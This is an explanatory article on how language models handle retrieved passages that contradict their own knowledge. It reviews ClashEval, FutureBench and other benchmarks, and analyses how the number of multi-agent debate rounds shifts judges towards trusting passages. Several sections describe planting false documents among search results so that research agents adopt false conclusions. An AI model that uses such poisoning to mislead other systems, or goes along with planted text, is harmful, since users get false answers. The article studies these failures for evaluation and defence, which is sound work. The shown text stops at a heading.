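# Multi-agent debate over retrieved evidence: accepting correct passages and resisting misleading ones as rounds increase

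## What can go wrong when a language model is given a retrieved passage?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system fetches text relevant to a question, and a language model reads that text before answering. Chatbots that search the web work this way. RAG exists because a model's parametric knowledge, meaning what it can answer from its weights alone, has gaps. This knowledge stops at the date when training ended, leaves out whatever was never public, and is patchy on obscure subjects.

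Problems arise when a retrieved passage contradicts the model's parametric knowledge. Often the passage is right and the model is wrong, and RAG is meant to correct such errors. But search systems also retrieve satire, outdated pages and plain errors. In 2024 Google's AI summaries advised people to eat rocks and put glue on pizza, and Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) suspect in *ClashEval* that erroneous or satirical pages in the search results were to blame. A model therefore has to decide how far to trust a passage, usually with only the text and its own knowledge to go on. One proposed solution is multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model argue before an answer goes to the user. The length of the debate affects the result, and the errors a single model makes help explain why.

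### Two kinds of error

Wu and his co-authors built the ClashEval benchmark to study conflicts between a model's own answer and a retrieved passage. One of its questions asks for the year of the census that counted 35 people in the Iranian village of Lukhi. The correct year is 2006. A model's prior answer is the one it gives without a passage, and the context answer is the one the passage supports. The original text is the clean passage, and its context answer is 2006. An experimenter makes a perturbed passage by replacing the year with a false one and leaving the other words unchanged.

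*When to Trust Context* (Zhou, Wu et al., 2025) uses this same question as an illustration, with 1966 and 2106 as false values. The offset is the distance between the false value and the true one, which is 40 years for 1966 and 100 for 2106. The 2106 error is easier to catch. It takes no knowledge of Lukhi, because a census from that year cannot have happened yet. A census in 1966 is plausible, so a model can catch that error only if it has some memory of the right year.

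Suppose the model's prior answer is 1996 and the passage is clean. If the model reads the passage and still answers 1996, that is prior bias. Now suppose the prior answer is 2006, which is right, and the passage has 1966 in it. If the model switches to 1966, that is context bias. Wu and colleagues define both as conditional probabilities. Write *q* for the question, *c* for the passage, *r(q)* for the prior answer and *r(q|c)* for the answer after reading:

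- Prior bias = Pr( *r(q|c)* wrong | *c* right, *r(q)* wrong )
- Context bias = Pr( *r(q|c)* wrong | *c* wrong, *r(q)* right )

The condition after the vertical bar restricts each measure to questions where exactly one of the two sources, memory or the passage, is right. Only on these questions does choosing between the sources affect whether the answer is correct. Read strictly, the definitions also count a reply that matches neither source as an error, but Wu and colleagues list such replies separately in their main results.

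A test of gullibility needs both correct and false passages to distinguish a model that judges each passage from one that always ignores or always copies them. A model that ignores every passage would pass a test with only false ones. Its context bias is zero because it never gives up a correct answer, but its prior bias is 100% because it never accepts a correction. Such a model would lose the large gain in accuracy that correct passages can bring. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model of 2024, answered 46.7% of ClashEval's questions correctly with no passage and 94.1% with the correct one. A model that copies every passage has no prior bias and total context bias, and it would do well on a test with only correct passages.

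According to *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), a later study of how to handle knowledge conflicts, 89% of ClashEval's records are perturbed. A single score over all the records therefore gives models that distrust the passage a much larger advantage than they would have in ordinary use, where most pages on a drug dosage or a census are presumably right. Wu and colleagues caution that their error rates are not estimates for real-world use.

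### ClashEval and the models of 2024

ClashEval reports 1,294 questions, although its counts for each domain add up to 1,278. The six domains are drug dosages, news, sports records, dates, names and locations. The dosages come from UpToDate, a reference site for clinicians, the news from Associated Press stories of March 2024, and the rest from Wikipedia. GPT-4o wrote the questions from the source pages, and the researchers removed those whose answers did not fit a fixed format. They included news stories that were too recent for the models to have in memory, so that almost no model could answer the news questions without the passage.

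Wu and colleagues varied how far the false values were from the true ones. For dosages, sports records and news figures, they multiplied the true number by ten different factors, from 0.1 to 10. For dates, they moved the year in steps of 20, up to a century in either direction. They altered names and places to three degrees, so Bob Green might become Rob Greene (slight), Bilgorn Grevalle (significant) or Blob Lawnface (comical).

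Wu and colleagues then ran six models with a standard prompt that told them to use the retrieved text to answer. The table gives their results for the questions on which only one source was right.

| Model | False passage, correct prior answer: kept it | False passage, correct prior answer: took the false one | False passage, correct prior answer: gave something else | Correct passage, wrong prior answer: kept it |
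|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5% | 31.3% | 10.2% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6% | 40.1% | 16.3% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.8% | 49.0% | 12.2% | 7.4% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 60.8% | 6.5% | 4.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% | 62.6% | 13.7% | 5.7% |
| Llama-3 | 20.8% | 52.9% | 26.3% | 4.1% |

These models are now history, but the lopsidedness is worth keeping in mind. A false passage displaced a correct answer between 31% and 63% of the time. A correct passage almost always dislodged a wrong one. General ability was a poor guide: GPT-4o led a popular chatbot leaderboard in June 2024, yet it took the false answer more often than the smaller Claude Sonnet did. (A summary table in the same paper lists bias figures exactly half as large, 30.4% for GPT-4o, so anyone comparing studies should check which set a number comes from.)

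By contrast, *Task Matters* (2025) cites earlier studies, from 2021 and 2022, in which models tended to stick to what they had learned in training when the prompt contradicted it. It also cites a later finding that a model was more likely to keep a wrong prior answer if that answer appeared anywhere in the text, even as a distractor. How much a model relies on the text rather than its training therefore depends on the model, the text and, as later results show, the instruction.

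The further a passage's value lay from a model's prior answer, the less often the models of 2024 adopted it. For example, GPT-4o was asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic drug, for agitation. Its prior answer was 20 mg, while the source page gave 30 mg. When shown the original passage, GPT-4o corrected its answer to 30 mg. It also adopted the value from a passage changed to say 45 mg, but when the passage said 300 mg, it went back to 20 mg.

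The other was confidence, which Wu and colleagues measured by the probability that a model assigned to the words of its prior answer. Across domains and models, the chance of following the passage fell as this probability rose, with fitted linear slopes between -0.1 and -0.45. At the steepest slope, a rise of 10 percentage points in the probability went with a fall of 4.5 points in the chance of following the passage. Both tendencies are sensible up to a point, since an implausible value is more likely to be false and an answer the model is unsure of is more likely to be wrong. But they offer little protection when a passage contains a small error about a fact the model is unsure of, because the false value is plausible and the model has little confidence in its own answer.

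Attempts to reduce context bias also made models less likely to use correct passages. When Wu and colleagues added four related documents to the main one, GPT-4o took the false answer 38.3% of the time instead of 58.2% (this comparison has its own baseline), but its use of correct passages fell slightly, from 90.3% to 86.8%. Claude Opus's use of correct passages fell more, from 90.1% to 77.8%. They also tried a rule that picks the prior answer or the context answer, whichever has the higher probability relative to the usual range for its kind. With this rule, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4% and its context bias fell by about two thirds, but its prior bias quadrupled from a very low base.

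### Models and search agents in 2026

*FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) is the closest thing to an up-to-date replication for single models. It pairs each of 3,629 questions about dated news events with a true passage, a false passage and a passage without the answer. It also tests each model on every question without a passage, to identify the questions that the model can answer alone. On those questions, GPT-5.1 adopted the false passage's answer 33.1% of the time and o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI reasoning model, 21.9%. DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4.1 Mini did so between 63% and 74% of the time.

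The two better figures may well reflect progress since GPT-4o's 60.8% in 2024, but differences between the tests could account for some of the gap. Lai and Huang's basic prompt mentioned that the passage might be incorrect and asked for the answer the model believed. ClashEval's standard prompt did neither. A language model wrote nearly all of Lai and Huang's false passages from scratch as fluent news accounts, whereas ClashEval changed one value in a real page. All the models in FutureBench predate 2026, so the newest systems may behave differently.

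The wording of the prompt had a large effect. Lai and Huang tried a second prompt that told the model to check whether the passage was sufficient and trustworthy, but to treat it as the primary basis for the answer. On events from before the models' training cut-offs, this prompt raised GPT-5.1's adoption of false answers from 42.7% to 74.8%, and o4-mini's from 33.9% to 87.0%. GPT-5.1's accuracy on true passages also fell, from 92.3% to 62.5%, mostly because it declined to answer more often. A third prompt warned of deliberately misleading text and told the model to give its own knowledge precedence. This lowered GPT-5.1's adoption of false answers to 12.9% on the items it could answer alone, and hardly changed its accuracy on true passages.

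Such a warning has limited effect when the model doesn't know the correct answer itself. On their own, the six models could answer at most 10% of questions about events after the cut-offs, and under the basic prompt they adopted between 72% and 94% of the planted answers to these questions. The warning lowered o4-mini's rate on the most recent of these events only from 82.3% to 75.2%.

*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) sets out the usual classification of knowledge conflicts: a passage may contradict the model's memory, documents may contradict one another, or the model's memory may be inconsistent, so that a reworded question gets a different answer. ClashEval and FutureBench deal with conflicts between a passage and the model's memory. Search agents, which run a series of searches and piece together an answer from the results, mostly encounter documents that contradict one another.

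*DRNOISE* (2026) is a benchmark of 100 tasks built around that situation. One task asks which supplier held a valid safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and also delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No document states the answer, so an agent has to work it out by combining vendor lists, certificate dates and delivery records. Two separate chains of records lead to the same supplier. The noisy version of the task keeps everything in the searchable collection and adds one short trade-magazine review that names a different supplier outright.

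That single document sharply reduced the accuracy of four otherwise strong models. Gemini 3.5 Flash fell from 96.3% correct to 26.0%, GPT-5.4 from 81.7% to 15.7%, MiMo v2.5 from 82.0% to 1.0% and DeepSeek V4 Flash from 88.7% to 1.0%. Each model gave the planted value on between 73% and 98% of the tasks it had solved in the clean version.

GPT-5.4's search records suggest why. In every noisy run the agent found at least one true record, but it searched an average of 4.5 times instead of 7.1, and it assembled a complete chain of records in 16 tasks instead of 45. When it was given all the records at once, it scored 100 out of 100 without the false review and 91 with it. So the model could usually weigh the evidence once it had all of it, and it failed mostly because it stopped searching too early. A general instruction to verify what it retrieved raised its noisy score from 12 to 28. Instructions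 to check summaries in particular against the underlying records raised it to 64 or 67, but those come close to telling the model that the review is false.

These results show how little it takes to mislead a current system, though they don't measure context bias in ClashEval's sense, since the suppliers seem to be invented and a model would have no correct prior answer to lose. Other work from 2026 has similar findings. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, planted false documents among the sources of agents that write long research reports. No report endorsed the false conclusion without a planted document, but 54.7% did with one, on average across six combinations of agent and model, and further documents added little. Google's Gemini Deep Research accepted 27% of the false conclusions after one document and 54% after three. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) reports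 that the accuracy of six frontier models collapsed when one plausible false article was the top search result, although the models had unlimited access to truthful pages.

Zhu and colleagues used a document only if five models with search access all said, when asked, that it was misleading. Agents running on some of those same models then fell for the documents. This bears directly on debate because models often seem able to spot a falsehood when asked to look for one, but fail to look when they are writing a report.

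### Multi-agent debate

A procedure that makes the model address this question would therefore be useful, and multi-agent debate is one candidate. In its basic form, several copies of a language model, called debaters, each give an answer, read the others' answers, and then criticise them or revise their own. After the opening answers, each round is an exchange in which every debater speaks once. The transcript is the written record of the debate so far. Designs differ mainly in how the debate ends.

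In a judge debate, another copy of the model decides the answer. Zhou and colleagues first obtain the prior answer and the context answer, then assign one debater to defend each. For Lukhi with the perturbed passage, the debater defending the context answer would argue for 1966 and the other, if the model remembers correctly, for 2006. After a fixed number of rounds, the judge reads the question, the passage and the transcript, picks an answer and briefly justifies it.

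A naive debate has no judge and no assigned sides. In the version that Zhou and colleagues ran, three copies of the model read the passage and answer independently. In each round, each copy reads the others' answers, considers how plausible they are, and keeps or changes its own. The debate stops as soon as all three agree. If they disagree after five rounds, the majority answer is used.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed learning the truth from a debate between AI systems in 2018, as a method for AI safety, before debate was used on retrieved text. According to Zhou and colleagues' summary of the work since then, mutual criticism was supposed to make models deliberate, reduce hallucinations, and often let even a weak judge pick out the correct answer. Debate is attractive for conflicts between a passage and a model's memory because a single model that reads the passage may drift towards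 it without weighing the alternative. In a judge debate, each source has an advocate, so neither should win by default. If the judge overlooked the impossible date in a passage about a census in 2106, a debater could point it out.

There are also reasons to be cautious about debate. Earlier designs mostly gave every debater the same information, and few researchers had studied what happens when a model's memory conflicts with the retrieved text. This kind of debate also adds no new facts, because the debaters and the judge are copies of one model and none of them searches for a second source. It can only make better use of what the passage and the weights already contain. Zhou and colleagues tested whether it does this on five models, with debates of one, three and five rounds.

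## What happens to accuracy between one round of debate and five?

In all five models, longer debates made the judge much better at using correct passages and worse at answering when the passage was false. With GPT-4o, the share of questions the judge answered correctly when given a correct passage (clean accuracy) rose from 70.0% after one round to 96.0% after five. The share it answered correctly when given a false passage (perturbed accuracy) fell from 57.3% to 45.3%. Both changes were nearly complete by round three.

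### The protocol

Zhou and colleagues used 600 test items from ClashEval, 300 with a clean passage and 300 with a perturbed one. The false values in the perturbed passages differed from the true ones by 20, 40, 60, 100 or 200. They do not report the size of each offset group, but every judge-debate score at a single offset is a multiple of 1/60, which is consistent with five equal groups of 60.

Each item then went through a judge debate, in which one copy of the model defended the context answer, another defended the prior answer and a third acted as judge. Both debaters started with the same instructions except for the answer to defend, and each turn was limited to 300 tokens (a little over 200 words). The judge gave its answer after one, three or five rounds. That answer counted as correct only if it matched the true one exactly, so 2005 was wrong if the true answer was 2006.

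Zhou and colleagues set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's word choices, to zero, so repeating a debate should produce nearly the same transcript. A five-round debate presumably also begins with the same exchange as the one-round debate on the same question, unless the debaters knew in advance how many rounds they had. If so, comparing the two is close to comparing the same debate after one round and after five.

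The paper does not specify which debater speaks last. It is also unclear whether the debater for the prior answer sees the passage, because one sentence describes only the opposing debater as receiving it, while another says that standard debates give both sides the same input. In the Lukhi example, the debater for 2006 could quote the passage and attack it if it received the passage, but otherwise had to argue from memory alone.

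It is also not entirely clear which questions the test included. ClashEval covers six domains, but an offset of 20 or 40 makes most sense for years, the only answers that Wu and colleagues shifted by a fixed amount. Their largest shift was 100, so Zhou and colleagues must have created the offset of 200 themselves.

The scores also suggest that the items were mostly about years. In the original ClashEval tests, GPT-3.5 answered 98.0% of the year questions correctly when it had the right passage, but only 87.9% of all questions. In the new test, it scored 99.3% with a clean passage and four worked examples. If the items were mostly about years, the results may not carry over to drug doses or names. Many of the year questions would also have had to appear more than once among the 600 items, because ClashEval has only 200 of them.

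### Accuracy by round

| Model | Clean, 1 round | Clean, 3 rounds | Clean, 5 rounds | Perturbed, 1 round | Perturbed, 3 rounds | Perturbed, 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 36.7% | 83.3% | 90.3% | 24.0% | 14.0% | 17.0% |
| GPT-4o | 70.0% | 96.0% | 96.0% | 57.3% | 45.7% | 45.3% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 55.7% | 94.7% | 97.0% | 26.3% | 21.7% | 21.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 61.7% | 98.7% | 99.3% | 50.3% | 30.0% | 24.7% |
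| Llama 3.3-70B | 56.7% | 92.3% | 93.3% | 35.7% | 28.3% | 25.7% |

With only one round of debate, the models lost much of the benefit of retrieving a correct passage. Each model gets at least 98.7% of the clean questions right when it simply reads the passage and answers, but after one round GPT-3.5, which did worst, scored 36.7%. It would have scored about 32% from memory alone, so its judge behaved almost as if it had no passage.

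Zhou and colleagues write that clean accuracy rises steadily with more rounds and is close to 100% by round three, but the table shows a jump followed by a plateau. Each model had made between 87% and 100% of its total gain by round three, when GPT-3.5's clean accuracy was still 83.3%. Nobody ran the judge after two rounds, so the jump could have come with the second exchange or the third. The judge also wasn't run on the opening answers alone, so it is unknown whether the first exchange moved it towards memory or towards the passage.

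Accuracy on perturbed passages fell by less than accuracy on clean passages rose, and the size of the fall varied more between models. Sonnet 3.7's accuracy on perturbed passages halved. It ranked second to GPT-4o on these passages after one round, but was slightly behind Llama after five. By then it also had the highest accuracy of the five models on clean passages, at 99.3%. Sonnet 3.7 was the newest model tested, so newer models are not necessarily better at resisting misleading passages.

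GPT-3.5 is an exception to the general pattern, since its perturbed accuracy fell from 24.0% to 14.0% and then rose to 17.0%. That rise represents nine questions out of 300, five of them at offset 100. GPT-4o lost only one more question after round three. Only Sonnet 3.7 and Llama kept falling by more than a point, losing 5.3 and 2.7 points respectively.

### What perturbed accuracy measures

A judge can reject a false passage and still score zero on perturbed accuracy, so it is not a measure of scepticism. Suppose the passage about Lukhi gives 1966, the model's answer from memory is 1996, and the correct year is 2006. The debaters then defend 1966 and 1996, and neither argues for 2006. A judge that rejects the passage and picks 1996 scores zero, as does one that accepts the passage.

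Zhou and colleagues' "Golden Baseline" indicates how common this situation was. It is the score a system would get if it trusted every clean passage and fell back on memory for every perturbed one. On perturbed passages, it was 50.0% for GPT-4o, about 48% for the two Claude models and 31.7% for GPT-3.5. (Llama's figures are identical to Haiku 3.5's at every offset, which looks like a copying error.) If the debates used similar prior answers, about half of those over false passages, and about two thirds with GPT-3.5, were between two wrong answers.

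Differences between models on perturbed passages therefore depend as much on each model's knowledge as on what its judge accepts. After one round, GPT-3.5 scored 24.0% and GPT-4o scored 57.3%, but GPT-3.5 could hardly have scored much above 32%. Changes within one model are easier to interpret, because its knowledge stays the same from round to round.

GPT-4o's one-round debates beat the reference score by seven points, although that score is supposed to be a theoretical upper bound. Part of the gap could be chance. Debating may also help a model recall a fact that it misses when it answers straight away, and the unaltered parts of a passage may contain clues to the true value. Haiku 3.5, by contrast, scored lower than expected. Its one-round judge seems to have kept the answer from memory on most of the clean questions where memory and passage disagreed. Doing the same on perturbed passages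 should have given it a score close to 48%, but it scored 26.3%. The prior answers in its debates may have been worse than those behind the reference score, or the judge may often have given an answer that matched neither memory nor the passage.

Perturbed accuracy also treats all wrong answers alike, whether the judge adopted the passage's false value, kept the model's own mistake or gave another wrong answer. Only the first counts as context bias, and only when the prior answer was right. Zhou and colleagues come closer to measuring trust by separately plotting how often the judge chose the prior answer, right or wrong. By the end of the longest debates over small errors, it did so less than 20% of the time with GPT-3.5 and Sonnet 3.7. GPT-3.5's perturbed accuracy had little room to fall, so it understates how far the judge had moved away from the prior answer.

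Clean accuracy has a similar but milder limitation. When the model already knows the answer and the passage is right, both debaters defend the same answer and the judge has nothing to decide. If GPT-4o knew about half the answers in the clean half as well, its rise from 70% to 96% came entirely from the questions it didn't know. On those questions, the judge would have gone from accepting about 40% of the correct passages to about 92%.

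### Subtle and blatant errors

Perturbed accuracy fell mostly where the errors were small. The following table gives the percentage of correct answers after one, three and five rounds.

| Model | Offset 20 | Offset 40 | Offset 60 | Offset 100 | Offset 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 25.0 → 5.0 → 10.0 | 21.7 → 11.7 → 13.3 | 28.3 → 20.0 → 16.7 | 18.3 → 11.7 → 20.0 | 26.7 → 21.7 → 25.0 |
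| GPT-4o | 56.7 → 35.0 → 33.3 | 53.3 → 45.0 → 41.7 | 58.3 → 48.3 → 48.3 | 58.3 → 48.3 → 48.3 | 60.0 → 51.7 → 55.0 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 28.3 → 15.0 → 15.0 | 26.7 → 20.0 → 15.0 | 25.0 → 23.3 → 21.7 | 18.3 → 20.0 → 21.7 | 33.3 → 30.0 → 31.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 46.7 → 15.0 → 3.3 | 43.3 → 18.3 → 10.0 | 56.7 → 30.0 → 23.3 | 48.3 → 41.7 → 40.0 | 56.7 → 45.0 → 46.7 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 35.0 → 16.7 → 15.0 | 40.0 → 18.3 → 15.0 | 33.3 → 31.7 → 33.3 | 28.3 → 35.0 → 31.7 | 41.7 → 40.0 → 33.3 |

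Sonnet 3.7 shows the contrast best. At offset 20, the smallest error, it answered 28 of 60 questions correctly after one round and only 2 after five. At offset 200, the largest, its score fell from 34 to 28. The size of the error therefore made much more difference after five rounds than after one.

The other models show weaker versions of the same pattern. With offsets 20, 40 and 60 combined, GPT-4o and Llama each lost 15.0 points between one round and five, GPT-3.5 lost 11.7 and Haiku 3.5 lost 9.4, compared with 36.7 for Sonnet. Zhou and colleagues mention the steeper decline on small errors only for GPT-4o, Sonnet and Llama, citing the plots of how often the judge preferred the prior answer. The accuracy figures show the same decline for Haiku and GPT-3.5.

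They also claim that blatant errors, meaning offsets of 100 and 200, remain consistently detectable however long the debate runs. For GPT-3.5 and Haiku 3.5, the trend at least supports this. On the 120 questions with blatant errors, GPT-3.5 got 27 right after one round and 27 after five, with a dip to 20 in between, while Haiku went from 31 to 32. Llama fell from 42 to 39, with all of the loss at offset 200, where its accuracy dropped by 8.3 percentage points.

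GPT-4o and Sonnet 3.7 fit the claim less well. On the blatant errors, GPT-4o fell from 71 correct answers to 62, and Sonnet fell from 63 to 52. GPT-4o's loss at offset 100 was 10 points, the same as at offset 60. These losses are much smaller than the ones on subtle errors, and they come from the two models that started with the most correct answers.

The accuracy figures also suggest that "detectable" overstates how often Haiku caught blatant errors. After five rounds, Haiku correctly answered 26.7% of the questions with blatant errors, compared with a reference score of 46.7% on the same questions. Longer debate didn't make Haiku worse on these questions, but Haiku apparently missed many of the errors from the start, unless its debates began from weaker prior answers.

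The size of the offset is only a rough guide to how absurd a false value looks, because it ignores direction. Adding 60 to a recent year gives an impossible future date, like that of the 2106 census in Lukhi, while subtracting 100 often gives an ordinary past date. Separating the results by direction might show a sharper divide between impossible and merely wrong dates, but the published figures combine additions and subtractions.

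### Sampling error

Zhou and colleagues report no error bars. The standard error of a score *p* on *n* questions is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and the 95% margin is about twice that in either direction. With 300 questions, the margin is about 5.7 points for a score near 50% and about 2.2 points for a score of 96%. With the 60 questions at a single offset, the margin for a score near 50% is almost 13 points.

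A change in accuracy between two rounds includes the error in both scores. The table below shows the changes in perturbed accuracy with 95% margins of error, assuming each round used a fresh sample of questions.

| Model | Change from 1 round to 5, in points | Change from 3 rounds to 5, in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | −7.0 ± 6.4 | +3.0 ± 5.8 |
| GPT-4o | −12.0 ± 7.9 | −0.3 ± 8.0 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | −5.3 ± 6.8 | −0.7 ± 6.6 |
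| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | −25.7 ± 7.5 | −5.3 ± 7.1 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | −10.0 ± 7.3 | −2.7 ± 7.1 |

On misleading passages, four of the five losses in accuracy between one round and five exceed their margins of error, GPT-3.5's only just, while Haiku's does not. The changes after round three, including GPT-3.5's partial recovery and Sonnet's further decline, are too small to interpret. On clean passages, the gains of 26 to 47 points between one round and three are far too large to be chance. After round three, only GPT-3.5's further gain of 7.0 points is distinguishable from noise.

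These margins are probably too wide in one respect and too narrow in another. They are too wide because debates of different lengths used the same questions, so much of the luck in which questions were hard cancels out in the comparison. An exact calculation would require knowing which questions changed from right to wrong and which from wrong to right, and the paper gives only totals. The margins are too narrow if some questions appeared several times, because the 300 items would then carry less information than 300 separate questions. All five models lost accuracy, which makes chance a less likely explanation than any single row suggests, although the results aren't independent because the models all faced the same test.

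At a single offset, only large changes are reliable. Sonnet's losses at offsets 20, 40 and 60 are clear, as are Llama's at 20 and 40 and GPT-4o's at 20. GPT-3.5's loss of 15.0 points at offset 20 barely exceeds its margin of 13.3, and with 25 such comparisons, one or two could exceed their margins by chance. Pooling offsets 20 to 60 is more reliable because it gives 180 questions per model. All five models' pooled losses exceed their margins, including Haiku's loss of 9.4 points, which has a margin of 8.5.

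No model's change at offset 100 or 200 exceeds its margin of error, so the losses of GPT-4o and Sonnet could be noise. But the test was too small to establish that accuracy on blatant errors is stable, because with 60 questions a real drop of 10 points would often go unnoticed.

### Newer models

The experiment used models released between 2023 and February 2025, the most recent being Sonnet 3.7. Zhou and colleagues posted the paper on 6 June 2025 and do not seem to have revised it since. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on newer models.

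The experiment would now be difficult to repeat exactly because Anthropic retired both Claude models from its own platforms on 19 February 2026, according to its *Model deprecations* page. Claude models from version 4.7 onwards also accept only the default temperature, so they can't be run at zero as in the original. The Llama part is easier to repeat, since anyone can download the weights. Zhou and colleagues needed about seven hours on three H100 graphics processors to run five-round debates over all 600 questions with a local Llama model.

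Research on newer models gives only indirect evidence. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compared full debates with versions that stopped after the opening statements, on coding and reasoning tasks. In three of its five model pairings, including Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3 Flash, the judge reached the same verdict with or without the later rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases. GPT-4o's judge must have changed its answer on at least 26% of the clean questions between rounds one and three. The newer judges may be steadier, but the comparison can't settle this because a judge can often check code for itself, which it can't do with a fact like the date of a village census.

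*Parameters vs. Context* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, September 2026) is closer in subject, but it used debates over correct and misleading passages to produce training data for a single model, which then answers without debate. A weaker model proposes answers, a stronger one criticises them, and a third, between them in ability, decides when to stop. Because this judge sets the number of rounds, the debates don't test how length affects the verdict. But Huang and colleagues did create a separate class of training examples for debates in which a correct answer appears in an intermediate round and is later replaced by a wrong one. They evidently considered this drift common enough to train against.

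## Does a longer debate judge better, or only trust the passage more?

For most of the models, a longer debate seems to increase trust in the passage more than it improves judgement, although the published totals aren't enough to be sure. Three rounds still beat one unless about two thirds or more of the passages are false. But one round is a weak baseline. When half the passages were correct and half were false, four of the five models did about as well or better by reading the passage and answering without debate as they did with three rounds.

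### Discrimination and response criterion

Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that studies decisions under uncertainty, separates two reasons why someone's mistakes might change. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* gives the example of a commuter who looks out of the window each morning, drives if it looks like rain and cycles if it doesn't. Learning to read the sky better would help the commuter get wet less often and make fewer needless drives. The commuter could also stay dry by driving on more of the doubtful mornings, but that would add needless drives.

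Skill at reading the sky is discrimination. The response criterion is how much evidence of rain the commuter needs before taking the car. A judge that decides whether to trust a passage has both as well. Suppose three judges each see 100 correct passages and 100 false ones:

| Judge | Correct passages accepted | False passages accepted | Right decisions out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50 | 16 | 134 |
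| Lenient | 84 | 50 | 134 |
| Sharp | 84 | 16 | 168 |

The lenient judge accepts 34 more correct passages than the strict one, but also 34 more false ones, so it is no better at telling them apart. The sharp judge is better at this, but it would score the same as the lenient judge on a test with only correct passages.

The usual formulas use only two numbers, the share of correct passages accepted (*H*) and the share of false passages accepted (*F*). The function *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1.

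- Discrimination: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)
- Criterion: *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The strict and lenient judges both have a *d′* of 1, with criteria of 0.5 and −0.5. The sharp judge has a *d′* of 2 and a criterion of 0.

Language models can be about equally accurate yet differ in how readily they act. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models know when to call an external tool. Two small models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, had almost the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64, but gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool and Phi-3.5-mini called it most of the time. Dong and colleagues also trained four models, each on the outputs of a copy of itself whose internal activations they had shifted. The training made the models readier to act but did not significantly change their discrimination, so a model can become more accepting without getting better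 at telling cases apart.

### Estimating discrimination from the debate scores

Zhou and colleagues don't report how often the judge accepted each kind of passage, but their accuracy figures allow a rough estimate. It needs the share of answers that the model knows from memory, *m*. The perturbed half of the golden baseline supplies this, because there the baseline is simply the model's accuracy from memory. Assume that *m* is the same for the clean questions, that the judge is always right when memory and passage are both right, and that all its other errors come from siding with the wrong source. Then:

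- *H* = (clean accuracy − *m*) / (1 − *m*)
- *F* = (*m* − perturbed accuracy) / *m*

For Sonnet 3.7, *m* is 47.7%. After three rounds, its clean accuracy was 98.7% and its perturbed accuracy was 30.0%. This implies that its judge accepted about 97% of the correct passages that contradicted a wrong memory and 37% of the false passages that contradicted a correct memory.

| Rounds | GPT-4o: correct accepted | GPT-4o: false accepted | GPT-4o: *d′* | Sonnet 3.7: correct accepted | Sonnet 3.7: false accepted | Sonnet 3.7: *d′* |
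|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | none | – | 27% | none | – |
| 3 | 92% | 9% | 2.8 | 97% | 37% | 2.3 |
| 5 | 92% | 9% | 2.7 | 99% | 48% | 2.3 |

Discrimination hardly changes between three rounds and five. It cannot be calculated for one round, because both models scored above the baseline there and the formula for *F* gives a negative number. However, the later discrimination would also fit the one-round results. A judge with Sonnet's later *d′* of 2.3 that was strict enough to accept only 27% of correct passages would accept about 0.2% of false ones. The same calculation for GPT-4o gives 0.1%. Both rates are practically the "none" in the table, so a change in criterion alone could account for both models' results.

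That does not show that discrimination stayed the same, because the estimate is sensitive to *m*. If debating helped GPT-4o recall 60% of the answers instead of 50%, its *d′* would rise from 1.0 after one round to 2.0 after three.

The results for Haiku 3.5 and GPT-3.5 don't fit the assumptions. Under them, Haiku's one-round judge would accept 15% of correct passages and 45% of false ones, which is worse than guessing. This more likely reflects the poor prior answers or stray replies already suspected in its debates. If *m* were about 26%, Haiku's scores would also be roughly consistent with a change in criterion alone.

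In principle, a debate can help a judge tell correct passages from misleading ones. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) treats the judge as an ideal statistician who updates on everything the debaters write. Such a judge does better with a debate when the arguments contain information about the truth that the opening answers did not. A debater who repeats the passage adds no such information, but one who points out that 2106 hasn't happened yet does, at least for a judge that missed it.

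### Why some scores exceed the ceiling

Sonnet 3.7's one-round debates, like GPT-4o's, beat the golden baseline, which is meant to be the best possible score. Sonnet 3.7 scored 50.3% against a baseline of 47.7%. Better recall through debate can't be the whole explanation, because methods without a judge also beat the baseline. When the false year was off by 200, GPT-4o got 61.7% right by just reading the passage and 71.7% in a naive debate, against a baseline of 50.0%.

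The ceiling depends on false passages being useless, but some contain clues to the correct answer. Wu and colleagues show an example in which GPT-4o was asked where Ivan Rybovalov was born. From memory, it incorrectly said Kharkiv, but when given a passage that said "Simpsonsopolis", it correctly answered Simferopol. Altered years can also contain clues. Adding 100 or 200 years to 2006 leaves the last two digits correct, so a model that notices that 2106 or 2206 is impossible could correct the century.

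The spread of the excess across offsets fits this explanation. In one-round debates, GPT-4o got 22 more questions right than the ceiling, 13 of them at offsets of 100 and 200, which make up two fifths of the test. Sonnet's net excess of eight questions came entirely from those two offsets. GPT-4o's other nine, at smaller offsets, could be due to chance, better recall or other clues in the text.

The ceiling should be about the same at every offset, since a model answering from memory never sees the false value. But GPT-3.5's ceiling is 21.7% at offset 100 and 41.7% at offset 200, and offset 100 has the lowest or second-lowest ceiling for every model. The offset groups probably contained different questions, with harder ones at 100, so comparisons between offsets partly reflect question difficulty. The estimates above leave out Llama because its published ceilings appear to be copied from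 Haiku's.

### When the longer debate pays

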